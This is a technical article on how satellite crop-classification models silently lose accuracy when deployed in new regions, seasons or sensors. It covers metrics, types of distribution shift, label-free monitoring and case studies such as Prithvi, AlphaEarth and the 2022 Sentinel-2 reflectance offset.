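# Detecting silent performance collapse when a model is deployed outside its training geography

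## How satellite crop models are built, deployed and checked

Silent performance collapse is a large fall in a deployed machine-learning model's accuracy that does not show in the signals its operator watches. It happens in satellite crop mapping, for example, where a model assigns a crop to every field or pixel in an area. The model learns from labels, which are records of what grew at particular places. Labels are plentiful in Europe and North America but scarce in much of sub-Saharan Africa, so organisations often train a model on labels from one area (the training region) and use it in another that lacks them (the deployment region). Governments rely on these maps for harvest estimates, food-security warnings and farm policy (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, 2026), so a wrong map can affect those decisions before anyone visits a field.

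### From satellite images to a crop map

WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency, is a convenient example of how satellite crop models are built, deployed and checked. In *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025) describe how they integrated a new model into it.

Crop models start with satellite images. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same ground every two to five days and record 13 bands of light, including near-infrared and shortwave infrared. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which is near-infrared minus red reflectance divided by their sum, rises as a field greens up and falls as the crop ripens. Wheat and barley can seldom be told apart in a single image but often can be from the NDVI curve over a season,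 because each crop has its own phenology (the seasonal timing of its growth). WorldCereal stores 18 months of observations for each pixel and adds radar images, elevation and weather.

Crop labels come from two main sources. In many countries, farmers who apply for subsidies must declare what they grow on each parcel, and the resulting registers cover whole regions. Elsewhere, survey teams visit fields, which is expensive. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the datasets from these surveys as small, sparse and clustered in space and time. WorldCereal's label store combines many sources, but its crop-type training set had about 63,000 samples of maize and only 5,000 of millet and sorghum combined.

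For the classifier, Butsko and colleagues used Presto, a geospatial foundation model that its developers had pretrained on unlabelled satellite data from around the world. The WorldCereal team then adapted it with labelled samples. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it assigns a high probability to the crop recorded for each sample. The finished classifier takes a pixel's time series and returns a probability for each of eight classes, including maize, wheat, sunflower and "other".

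Developers check the classifier by holding back some labels and scoring its predictions on them. Presto's macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1, averaged over crops) was 0.81 when a random fifth of the labels was held back, but 0.65 when whole countries were held back, among them Brazil, Ethiopia and Morocco. Rolf and colleagues explain that a random split overstates a model's accuracy because labels cluster. Neighbouring fields fall on both sides of the split, so the score measures accuracy near existing labels.

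WorldCereal lets users run a classifier over any region and any season since 2017. At 10 metres per pixel, the world's land area comes to nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, far too many to inspect, and users cannot measure the map's accuracy in a country without labels. Users often take a released model, already tuned to one country's fields, and apply it unchanged to another region and season. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common situation.

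### Overall accuracy and macro-F1

Overall accuracy is the share of pixels or fields that the model labels correctly. When one crop dominates, it can hide poor performance on the others. The table below, called a confusion matrix, uses invented data to compare a model's predictions for 1,000 cereal fields with the true labels.

| True crop | Predicted barley | Predicted wheat | Predicted rye | Total |
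|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 890 | 5 | 5 | 900 |
| Wheat | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Rye | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The model is right on the diagonal, 910 times, so overall accuracy is 91%. Yet it finds only 10 of the 60 wheat fields. The F1 score brings this out, crop by crop:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each crop, TP (true positives) is the number of its fields that the model labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of other fields that the model labels as that crop, and FN (false negatives) is the number of its fields that the model labels as another crop. The F1 score for wheat is 20 / (20 + 5 + 50) = 0.27. Barley scores 0.95 and rye 0.36. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, 0.53, so a rare crop counts as much as a common one.

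If the model degenerates until it labels every field barley, overall accuracy falls only one point, to 90%, while macro-F1 drops to 0.32. Anyone tracking only overall accuracy would miss that the model no longer identifies the other two crops.

Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in macro-F1. *SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu et al., 2026) trained neural networks on Swiss crop data and tested them on a held-out year, repeating this for each of five years. U-TAE averaged 77.7% overall accuracy and TSViT 77.1%, but their macro-F1 scores were 45.7% and 60.7%. Most of the macro-F1 difference came from rare crops, in a dataset where the most common class outnumbered the least common by more than 180,000 to one. The better metric depends on how the crop map will be used. A ministry estimating the national wheat harvest may care little about errors on tobacco, but such errors matter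 a lot to an agency that pays subsidies for minor crops.

### Silent collapse, visible failure and harmless change

Some failures leave a visible gap in the map, so the operator knows where not to trust it. For example, clouds may hide a district for two months, a download may break off, or the software may return a blank tile.

Kolluru and colleagues gave a model tuned to United States crops a set of images of Urbana, Illinois, taken outside the growing season. Its overall accuracy was 0.10, compared with 0.76 on well-timed images, but it still produced a crop map of the whole scene. Whether such a collapse is silent depends on what the operator monitors. An operator who checked the image dates against the local crop calendar would have caught the mistake immediately, but one who looked only at the map would not.

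What counts as a large drop in performance is also relative. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful when the model's performance falls excessively below its level under normal conditions. The operator has to decide how many points of accuracy count as excessive.

Many changes in the data do no harm. A wet spring may make every field greener than in the training years without making the predicted crops less accurate. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) therefore say that a monitor, a method that warns of possible model failure, should raise an alarm when the inputs have changed and the model performs worse, but not when the inputs have changed and the model performs as well as before. The second requirement is hard to meet for any method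 that only compares new inputs with old ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Trust a PFN* that such methods tend to react to benign shifts because they have no information about correct labels.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input x (here, a pixel's time series) changes, but the relation between x and the correct crop y stays the same. For example, an agency might switch to a satellite whose sensor gives slightly brighter readings for every field. The inputs change, but each growth curve still belongs to the same crop as before. A classifier that relies on the shape of the curve may lose no accuracy, while one that relies on absolute brightness may fail badly. If the brightening were strong enough to give maize the readings that soybean used to have, this would no longer be pure covariate shift, because the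 same x would now have a different correct y.

Under label shift, the proportions of the crops change while each crop looks the same. For example, the invented cereal model could be used in a region with more wheat, where there are 400 fields of barley, 500 of wheat and 100 of rye. If it recognises each crop exactly as often as before (99% of barley, 17% of wheat, 25% of rye), its overall accuracy falls from 91% to 50%. Accuracy falls because the model was always bad at recognising wheat, and wheat now makes up a larger share of the fields.

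Concept shift means that the same input comes to have a different correct label. *TimeMatch* (Nyborg, Pelletier and colleagues, 2021) compared NDVI curves from two parts of Europe and found that crops follow similar curves at different times of year. It warns that spring barley in one region can resemble winter barley in another. For example, a curve that peaks in mid-May might indicate winter barley in a cool training region but spring barley in a warmer deployment region, where crops ripen earlier. A classifier trained in the cool region would then label the spring barley as winter barley. Nyborg and colleagues point out that timing may be the main difference between the two crops, so training the classifier to ignore it is a doubtful remedy.

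Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on the model's inputs. Lauber and colleagues tested models that place each image by accumulated warmth as well as by calendar date. If the input includes warmth, the two barleys may become distinguishable again.

When a crop classifier moves to a new region, both the crop proportions and the satellite features change, and Kluger, Wang and Lobell (2021) address the two changes together in *Two Shifts for Crop Mapping*. *Ground-to-Satellite Knowledge Distillation for Crop Classification under Temporal and Geographic Shift* (2026) lists climate, phenology, land management and satellite imaging conditions as causes of such shifts.

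### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right. Silent collapse would hardly be a problem if models were well calibrated everywhere, because operators could estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence.

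Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − mean confidence in the group|

Kolluru and colleagues use 15 groups of equal width, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose 60% of the predictions have a mean confidence of 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40% have a mean confidence of 0.6 and are right 50% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. In a deployment region, the confidences stay the same, but accuracy in the two groups drops to 40% and 30%. The ECE is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Mean confidence is 0.78 in both regions, but overall accuracy falls from 74% to 36%.

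Computing ECE requires labels, so an operator in an unlabelled region sees the 0.78 but cannot compute the 36%. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee a good map. In the Swiss tests, U-TAE had a lower ECE than TSViT (0.77% against 1.86%) but was far worse on rare crops.

### Monitoring without labels

The operator still has the model's outputs, its inputs and the metadata. The outputs include the predicted crops, the model's confidence and the total area of each crop. The operator can compare these areas with official statistics where a country publishes them. The inputs are the band values and growth curves, which the operator can compare with the training data. The metadata covers location, sensor, image dates and cloud cover.

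Statistics computed from a classifier's input images and outputs do not measure its accuracy. Under a concept shift that changes the correct labels but not the distribution of the inputs, the classifier returns the same answers, so these statistics stay the same however far accuracy falls. Label-free monitoring therefore always rests on some assumption about the shift. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for a quantity that needs no labels and changes if and only if the model has deteriorated. They say that their candidate, disagreement between models, has this property only under certain assumptions.

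A monitor can miss a collapse, giving no alarm when accuracy falls sharply, or raise a false alarm when there has been no such fall. Most monitors produce a score and raise the alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces missed collapses but increases false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates the two kinds of case without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collapse scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three regions with a collapse score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The region with the collapse scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.65, the monitor misses one collapse and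 raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three collapses but raises one false alarm.

When collapses are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. If 10 of 200 districts have collapsed, and a monitor detects 9 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, 19 of its 28 alarms are false. Each may require a field visit, and people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong.

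Statistical guarantees are less useful here than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their 2026 monitor raises a false alarm with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the error rate the operator chooses and K is the number of reference batches used to calibrate the test. With α = 0.05 and K = 99, the limit is 6%. But the proof covers only new batches from the same distribution as the reference data, so the limit doesn't apply to alarms over harmless shifts, which an operator would also count as false.

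### Farm registers as an answer key

Measuring how often a monitor misses a collapse requires knowing the model's true accuracy in places where neither the model nor the monitor had labels. In most applications, this is difficult to find out. In agriculture, researchers can withhold a region's crop register, run the model and the monitor as if the region were unlabelled, and then use the register to calculate the model's accuracy.

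Europe has a large supply of crop labels for checking models. *EuroCrops v2.0* (Claverie, Chan and colleagues, 2026) collects the yearly declarations of European Union farmers from 18 paying agencies, the bodies that manage the subsidy data. It covers nearly 47 million parcels from between 2008 and 2023. Zaytar and colleagues chose five European regions for their experiments because every declared parcel has a label, which let them compute a model's true score and see how far off each estimate was.

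In *Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications*, Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues (2026) compared the European Union's satellite crop map with farmers' declarations for 304 parcels near Ferrara, Italy. The two agreed on 77% of pixels overall, but agreement was 99% for maize and 51% for soybean, with many soybean pixels mapped as rapeseed. In one parcel declared as soybean, the map labelled all 1,245 pixels as rapeseed. If the declaration was right, the map misclassified the whole parcel with no visible sign of uncertainty.

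When a model's prediction doesn't match the farmer's declaration, the model may not be wrong. Assouline and colleagues give four possible reasons for a mismatch: the farmer declared the wrong crop, the classifier confused similar crops, the declaration and the images refer to different moments, or the field changed use in between. In Switzerland, the register records the main crop planned for a parcel by 1 June, according to Lauber and colleagues, so maize registered for grain may be harvested as silage. The meaning of a crop code can also change. In the Dutch register, code 1926 stood for potatoes from 2009 to 2011 and for "other arable crops" from 2018, and anyone who missed the change would have blamed the model for errors it did not make. These label errors matter a good deal when accuracy falls by only three points, but little when it falls by 30.

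A more serious limit is that registers exist mostly in well-documented farming systems, so tests that use them mostly cover moving a model within or between such systems. Zaytar and colleagues also applied their method to three Kenyan datasets, but had no region-wide labels to compare the results with. An operator in Kenya therefore has to assume that a monitor which worked in France will work there too.

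## How accuracy falls in a new region or season

A crop classifier learns from one region's growing season, climate, crop mix, farming methods and class definitions, all of which can differ in the deployment region. When researchers have used local labels only for scoring, results have ranged from a loss of three points to a score little better than guessing.

### What changes between regions

Crops grow at different times of year in different places. Farmers in the northern corn belt of the United States plant corn in April and May and harvest it in September and October. Farmers in Serbia's Vojvodina region also grow wheat, barley and rapeseed, which they sow in autumn and harvest by early summer. A growth curve that is earlier or later than in the training region is a covariate shift. If it matches a different crop's curve from the training region, as with the two barleys, it is a concept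 shift.

Crop calendars also vary from year to year in the same place. *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers trained on 2023 images of three corn-belt sites on 2022 images of the same sites. At two sites the seasons were similar, and the best classifiers were nearly as accurate as models trained on 2022 labels. At the third, 2022 began cooler and wetter and ended in drought, so the fields greened up later and every classifier lost accuracy. Adding training data from 2021 helped, because the training set then covered more than one kind of season.

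Climate also affects how green a crop becomes. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, compared average NDVI curves from eight countries. The curves peaked at about 0.9 in France, the United Kingdom and the United States but lower in Argentina and Australia, possibly because crops there form thinner canopies. This is mainly covariate shift, because a less green corn field should still be labeled corn.

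A change in crop proportions is called label shift. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) used Indian survey data in which 52% of fields grew wheat and 25% mustard, a very different mix from the corn and soybean grown in Illinois. Some local crops may also have no class in the model. The model mislabels every field of such a crop unless it has an "other" class.

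Farming practice can change the correct forecast without changing the model's inputs. Chakravarty (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, tested models that forecast yield, the harvest per acre. The models did worst in the Prairie Gateway, a hot and dry farming region of the United States, and Chakravarty suggests irrigation as one reason. The weather data do not record irrigation, so a model that learned from rain-fed fields may forecast a poor harvest after a dry summer even where farmers watered the crop. This is a concept shift, because the same weather goes with a different yield.

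Finally, mapping agencies define their classes differently. Among the maps that Tong and Wang collected, the French farm register has 372 classes and the map of north-east China has three. Comparing a model with such a map requires a conversion table between the two legends. If the same piece of land falls in different classes under the two legends, this is also concept shift, even though the land has not changed.

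### A United States crop model on three continents

Kolluru and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes on Prithvi-EO-2.0, a geospatial foundation model from NASA and IBM with about 600 million parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it for crop mapping on about 5,000 labelled image samples from the United States. The fine-tuned model takes three images of a place, each with six bands at 30-metre resolution, and assigns every pixel to one of 13 classes, including corn, soybeans, winter wheat, cotton, forest, wetlands and open water.

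The team froze the model's weights, so it learned nothing from the new regions, and ran it on 37 scenes in 12 countries, ranging from about 600 to 30,000 square kilometres. No scene repeats a combination of region, cropping system and season from the fine-tuning data, not even the 12 in the United States. The team scored each prediction against a regional crop map of the same year, after converting that map's legend to the model's 13 classes. They left out pixels whose reference class had no counterpart among the 13. A user of the map would still see a label on those pixels, and it could well be wrong, so the scores may somewhat overstate the accuracy a user would experience.

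| Region | Reference map | Scenes | Overall accuracy | Macro-F1 | Overall accuracy with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cropland Data Layer | 12 | 0.646 | 0.336 | 0.666 |
| South America | MapBiomas | 7 | 0.552 | 0.188 | 0.663 |
| Canada | Annual Crop Inventory | 9 | 0.457 | 0.162 | 0.649 |
| Europe | EUCROPMAP | 9 | 0.402 | 0.245 | 0.442 |

Europe ranks last by overall accuracy, but by macro-F1 it ranks second and Canada ranks last. The rankings differ because a few land-cover classes dominate the Canadian scenes, and the model classifies much of that land correctly but misses the rarer crops. European scenes have a more even mix of classes. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, gives the same ranking as macro-F1.

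Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the decline to images that missed the local growing season, because accuracy also fell when they kept the place fixed and changed only the dates. That experiment shows that bad timing can cause a large loss, but it doesn't measure how much timing contributes to the accuracy gap between the United States and Europe.

Even within the season, the best image dates depend on the crops. On 20 of the scenes, Kolluru and colleagues varied the number of days between the three images. Mean overall accuracy was 0.489 at 15 days, when the images were nearly duplicates, and peaked at 0.597 at 75 days. Accuracy was highest at 75 days for corn and soybean scenes, 90 for wheat and mixed-crop scenes, and 60 for the two cotton and sorghum scenes. A schedule that suits corn and soybeans in Illinois may therefore be wrong for a wheat region.

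A larger model reduces the loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it. On the same images, the newer version of Prithvi was more accurate than the previous version, which has 100 million parameters, by 5.5 points in the United States and 10.5 points in Europe. The newer version still labelled most pixels in Europe wrongly.

### Merged classes and faulty reference maps

To find out how much of the loss came from class distinctions, Kolluru and colleagues merged the classes that the model confused most often: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". This left 10 classes. They combined rows and columns of the existing confusion matrices without rerunning the model. Merging classes cannot lower overall accuracy, because mix-ups between merged classes now count as correct and no correct prediction becomes wrong, so only the size of the gain is informative.

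The average gain was 8.4 points, but gains ranged from 2 points in the United States and 4 in Europe to 11 in South America and 19 in Canada. The last column of the table adds these gains to the original averages. With 10 classes, the United States, South America and Canada score almost the same, and only Europe remains far behind. Most of the apparent decline from the United States to South America and Canada therefore came from three pairs of classes.

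Kolluru and colleagues read the gain from merging three pairs of classes as a sign that mismatched legends cause a substantial part of the loss. A flooded forest, for instance, could reasonably count as forest or as wetland. But merging would produce the same gain if the legends agreed and the model could not tell the two classes apart. The gain is therefore an upper limit on how much of the loss legend differences explain for these three pairs. The team also chose the pairs using the same 37 scenes it used to measure the gain, which biases the gain upward.

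Only part of the improvement from merging classes is arithmetic, since mean kappa also rose from 0.331 to 0.394 and macro-F1 from 0.244 to 0.313. The largest gains came in scenes where the merged classes cover much of the land, such as Moncton in New Brunswick, where overall accuracy rose by 42 points. The merged legend's practical value depends on the user. Someone who needs to know where sorghum grows gains nothing from it, because it no longer separates sorghum from other crops.

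The reference maps also contain errors, because classifiers produced most of them. EUCROPMAP has a reported overall accuracy of 80.3%, so a model that labelled every European pixel correctly would score only about 0.80 against it. Prithvi's score of 0.402 is still only half of that.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) tested the United States reference, the Cropland Data Layer, at 385 random points in one block of Maine. Two people independently interpreted imagery of each point and then agreed on a label. The Cropland Data Layer matched their labels at 91.7% of the points. A classifier trained on the Cropland Data Layer matched them at 95.3%, apparently because it smoothed out some of the errors in its training labels. Scoring the classifier against the Cropland Data Layer would have counted it as wrong at the points where it was right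 and the reference was wrong. The test covered only one small area and only the distinction between cultivated and uncultivated land, which is easier than telling crops apart.

### Other models, other regions

*On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping* (Chang, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses in accuracy between continents. The team relabelled five crop datasets, from the United States, Europe, north-east China, South Africa and South America, as maize, soybean, rice, wheat or "other". A model trained on 4,000 images from four of the regions had an average F1 score of 0.17 to 0.36 in the fifth, compared with 0.48 to 0.85 when trained on 900 local images. Adding the 4,000 foreign images to the 900 local ones made the results worse in every region, which Chang and colleagues attributed to differences in class balance and field shape. The model was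 given only one image per place, so it could not use growth curves.

Later studies gave their models whole seasons of data, and these models transferred well over short distances. Long and colleagues trained classifiers to separate corn, soybean and everything else, using up to 400,000 labelled pixels from one corn-belt site. At a second corn-belt site, the best transferred classifier was 92.1% accurate, against 95.2% for one trained on 9,000 local labels. At the edge of the belt, where soybean dominates and the climate is closer to subtropical, the transferred classifiers often found less than half of the corn. In Serbia, the best transferred classifier was 74.8% accurate, against 85.5% with local training.

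The American scores in that study are probably too high. Long and colleagues took their corn and soybean labels only from pixels where the Cropland Data Layer recorded a steady rotation over eight years, and such fields are likely to be easier to classify. The Serbian labels came from field surveys. Overall accuracy in Serbia also overstates how well the model identified the two crops, because most of the samples there were "other", which it classified much more accurately.

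Foundation models do not reliably solve the problem. Google's AlphaEarth condenses a year of satellite data into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel, which users can feed to a simple classifier. Goyal and colleagues compared these embeddings with harmonic features, which describe the height and timing of a yearly wave fitted to each field's growth curve. They trained classifiers on fields in five United States counties and tested them on fields in northern India, and vice versa, using maize, rice and wheat, the three crops common to both.

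Within the United States, the embeddings gave F1 scores of 0.94 for maize and 0.89 for wheat. For classifiers trained in the United States and tested in India, macro-F1 was 0.326 with embeddings and 0.493 with harmonic features. A classifier that labeled every Indian field wheat would score about 0.30, if the test fields had the same crop proportions as the full Indian dataset. For classifiers trained in India and tested in the United States, macro-F1 was 0.198 with embeddings and 0.389 with harmonic features. Goyal and colleagues found that the embedding values differed more between the two countries than the harmonic features did. The Indian data cover a single year, and 94% of the fields are in one state, Uttar Pradesh, so the result may not hold for India as a whole.

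Tong and Wang ran a broader comparison with about 300,000 labelled pixels from eight countries. They trained models on data from France or the United States and tested them on other countries without local labels. Their own model, CropNet, is a small neural network that detects patterns jointly across neighbouring bands and dates. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmonic features | AlphaEarth | CropNet |
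|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Belgium | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| France | Netherlands | 78 | 93 | 96 |
| France | United Kingdom | 62 | 94 | 95 |
| United States | France | 52 | 62 | 87 |
| France | China | 75 | 40 | 80 |
| France | United States | 53 | 80 | 73 |
| United States | Australia | 65 | 46 | 87 |
| United States | Argentina | 54 | 29 | 74 |
| France | Argentina | 46 | 28 | 71 |

AlphaEarth performed excellently between neighbouring European countries but fell to 29% and 28% in Argentina. Part of this drop may occur because its embeddings summarise a calendar year, which splits the southern summer growing season across two embeddings. For southern countries, Tong and Wang shifted the start of their own image series by six months to match the southern season.

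A change to CropNet's training gives further evidence that growth timing matters. Tong and Wang randomly shifted and stretched the growth curves in time and varied their height, to imitate seasons the training country does not have. This raised the accuracy of the model trained on French data by seven points in the United States, but by only half a point in Belgium. The model trained on US data gained less than two points in Australia, probably because that data already covered many climates.

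Crop yield models lose accuracy in new regions too. Chakravarty tested two models on data from more than 1,200 United States counties, grouped into seven farming regions. GNN-RNN combines each county's weather with information from neighbouring counties, and MMST-ViT combines weather with satellite images. Both models trained on data from 2017 to 2021 and forecast 2022 yields, either in a region they had trained on or in one they had never seen. Across two crops and three choices of regions, their typical error was between 1% and 59% larger in the unseen region. In separate tests that left out one region at a time, R² was often negative, meaning the forecasts were worse than predicting the region's average yield for every county.

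### How predictable the loss is

Average accuracy tends to fall as the deployment region differs more from the training region, but distance on a map is only a rough guide. Kolluru and colleagues describe their four regions as a gradient of increasing distance from the training data, but this cannot be geographic distance because Canada comes after South America. Tong and Wang's harmonic features, trained on France, did better in China than in the nearby United Kingdom, although the two tests involved different crops.

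Accuracy also depends on which country is used for training and which for testing, so distance alone cannot explain the drop. AlphaEarth was 18 points more accurate when trained on France and tested on the United States than the other way round. For CropNet, training on the United States and testing on France was better by 14 points. Which country is the better source of training data therefore depends on the model, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

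Expert judgement did little better in Chakravarty's yield study. Before the final comparison, Chakravarty used geography, weather data and earlier test results to grade three transfers as easy, medium and hard. The relative loss increased in that order for only one of the four combinations of model and crop. For MMST-ViT's corn forecasts, the relative loss was largest on the "easy" transfer (19%) and smallest on the "medium" one (5%).

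Accuracy varies most between individual sites. Within the United States, Prithvi's overall accuracy was 0.844 at Kearney, Nebraska, but 0.455 at Dimmitt, Texas. Some foreign sites did as well as or better than American ones. Thizy-les-Bourgs in France, at 0.562, exceeded Dimmitt, and Santa Maria in Brazil, at 0.690, matched Wichita Falls in Texas. A forecast based on the European average of 0.40 would have been 16 points too low at Thizy-les-Bourgs and 16 points too high at Ravenna in Italy, where the model scored 0.24.

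## How accuracy falls with a new sensor or smaller fields

The same field can give a crop classifier different pixel values, depending on the camera, the weather, the processing software and how many pixels fit inside the field. Moving to a new region often changes all of these along with the crops. The camera or software can also change in a region where the model has worked for years.

### How a field becomes numbers

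Each pixel value is an average over a patch of ground. One of Prithvi's 30-metre pixels covers nine times the area of a 10-metre Sentinel-2 pixel, so it more often mixes a crop with a track, a hedge or the next field.

Sensors also record different wavelengths. One satellite's red band may cover slightly different wavelengths from another's, so the same leaf can have a different red value in each, and some sensors have no shortwave-infrared band. Viewing conditions also change the image. Haze brightens it, a low sun lengthens shadows, and a camera pointed straight down captures more soil between crop rows than one pointed from the side.

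Software then converts the signal into reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that the surface reflects, and stores it as a whole number. A change in this step can suddenly alter every pixel of every new image.

### The Sentinel-2 offset of 2022

The European Space Agency made such a change on 25 January 2022. Until then, its software stored Sentinel-2 reflectance multiplied by 10,000 and discarded negative values, which can occur over dark surfaces such as water. To keep them, the agency shifted the scale upwards by a constant for each band, according to its notice as reproduced on satellittdata.no. In *Sentinel-2 MSI Level-1c Band 10 values*, a thread on the agency's forum, users put the correction at −1,000:

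reflectance = (stored value − 1,000) / 10,000

Suppose a dense crop reflects 5% of red light and 40% of near-infrared. The old files stored these as 500 and 4,000, and the new ones store them as 1,500 and 5,000. Software that still only divides by 10,000 reads the new values as reflectances of 0.15 and 0.50. The difference between the bands is still 0.35, but their sum rises from 0.45 to 0.65, so NDVI falls from 0.78 to 0.54. The table also shows the effect of subtracting the offset twice.

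| Surface | Red | Near-infrared | Correct NDVI | NDVI with offset left in | NDVI with offset subtracted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense crop | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Bare soil | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

An NDVI of 1.40 is impossible for a real surface, so a range check would catch it. But 0.54 is normal for a thin or half-grown crop, and a classifier trained on older images may treat it as one. Crops in the ground on 25 January, such as European winter wheat, would also show a sudden drop in their growth curve that did not happen in the field.

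Both mistakes are easy to make because the stored values depend on where the user gets the image. In *Sentinel-2 processing baseline changes and harmonizeValues*, a thread on a data provider's forum, the provider explains that its service can convert new images to the old scale, while the raw files in its cloud storage keep the agency's new values. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user asks whether a software package was subtracting the offset from images that another distributor had already corrected.

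Even a correct subtraction turns a stored value of exactly 1,000 into 0, the code for missing data, as a user points out in *Radiometric Offset after PB04.00 turning values of 1000 to nodata*. According to *mind the upcoming Sentinel-2 L1C/L2A product format changes*, the announced release also adjusted the brightness difference between the two Sentinel-2 satellites then in orbit, so subtracting the offset may not restore the old values exactly. An operator can catch the change before running the model by reading the offset in the image metadata.

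### Missing bands and clouds

Kolluru and colleagues tested what happens when Prithvi loses one of its six bands. On 14 of their scenes, they replaced each band in turn with either its mean or zeros. The mean removes the band's information but leaves a plausible value, while zeros lie outside the band's normal range. When they used the mean, losing red did the most harm in every region. Zeros did more harm than the mean in every case, especially for the near-infrared and first shortwave-infrared bands.

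The reason is probably how inputs are scaled. Software usually subtracts a band's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose near-infrared reflectance has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and red has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04. After scaling, a mean fill becomes 0 in either band, which is an ordinary input. A fill of zero reflectance becomes −2 in red but −3.75 in near-infrared, a value that is very rare in training. The network then combines this extreme value with the five intact bands, which distorts its use of them too. Kolluru and colleagues suggest instead that the model infers canopy structure and moisture from the infrared bands, and that these cues must stay within a physically possible range.

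A range check on the inputs would catch the zeros but not the mean fill, which also reduces accuracy, though by less. Developers also face this choice when a new sensor lacks bands that a model expects. *PRUE* (Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pretrained models, many of which expect between 8 and 13 bands, on images with only four. Clay performed best, and its training included images with missing bands. But it also divides images into smaller patches than most of the others, so the test doesn't show how much that training helped.

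In a separate experiment, Kolluru and colleagues added artificial clouds and shadows to either one or all three of Prithvi's images of a place. Covering all three reduced accuracy more at every level of cover. When only one was covered, the two clear images preserved most of the seasonal signal. They rate the model as reliable below 15% cover, doubtful between 15% and 25%, and unreliable above 25%. These limits apply only to overall accuracy, for one model with three images.

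Clouds do not explain Prithvi's poor results in Europe. None of the nine European scenes had more than 3% cloud, and the scoring left out cloudy pixels.

### The same solar panels from two image providers

Comparisons between regions rarely show how much of a loss in accuracy comes from the images and how much from the place. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) could separate the two because it had photographs of the same roofs from both Google and the French mapping agency, IGN. The study trained a network to recognise whether an aerial image contains a rooftop solar panel, using Google images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel. It then changed the place, the resolution or the provider, one at a time.

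| Test images | F1 score | Share of panel images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Google, France, 20 cm | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, outside France, 20 cm | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, France, 10 cm | 0.89 | 81% |
| IGN, France, 20 cm | 0.46 | 32% |

The network missed 68% of the IGN images that contained panels but raised false alarms on only 3% of the images without panels. The resulting map would have omitted most of the panels without looking wrong, so a grid operator could easily have concluded that the area had little solar power.

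The IGN images contain enough information to find the panels, because a network trained on them scored 0.88 on IGN images and 0.91 on Google images. The network trained on Google images seems to have relied partly on fine detail that the IGN images lack. Blurring its training images raised its F1 score on IGN images from 0.44 (in a second run) to 0.74, but the network then reported a panel in 51% of the images that had none.

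The ranking of causes may not hold for crops. The images from outside France came from nearby areas, so Kasmi and colleagues think their test understates the effect of place. Solar panels also look much the same in any country, while a crop's appearance depends on the local season. The two image providers may also have photographed a roof on different dates, so part of the accuracy loss could come from changes on the ground.

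### Pixels on the edge of a field

A pixel that crosses a field's edge mixes the crop with whatever lies beyond it. If half the pixel is the dense crop from the NDVI example and half is bare soil, its red and near-infrared reflectances are 0.125 and 0.34. Its NDVI is then 0.46, which matches neither the crop nor the soil.

The share of mixed pixels rises quickly as fields shrink. A square field of 0.1 hectares has sides of 32 metres, and one of 5 hectares has sides of 224 metres. The values in the table are calculated for square fields with sides parallel to the pixel grid and one corner in the middle of a pixel.

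| Field | Pixel size | Pixels touching the field | Pixels crossing its edge | Pixels wholly inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ha | 10 m | 16 | 12 (75%) | 4 |
| 5 ha | 10 m | 529 | 88 (17%) | 441 |
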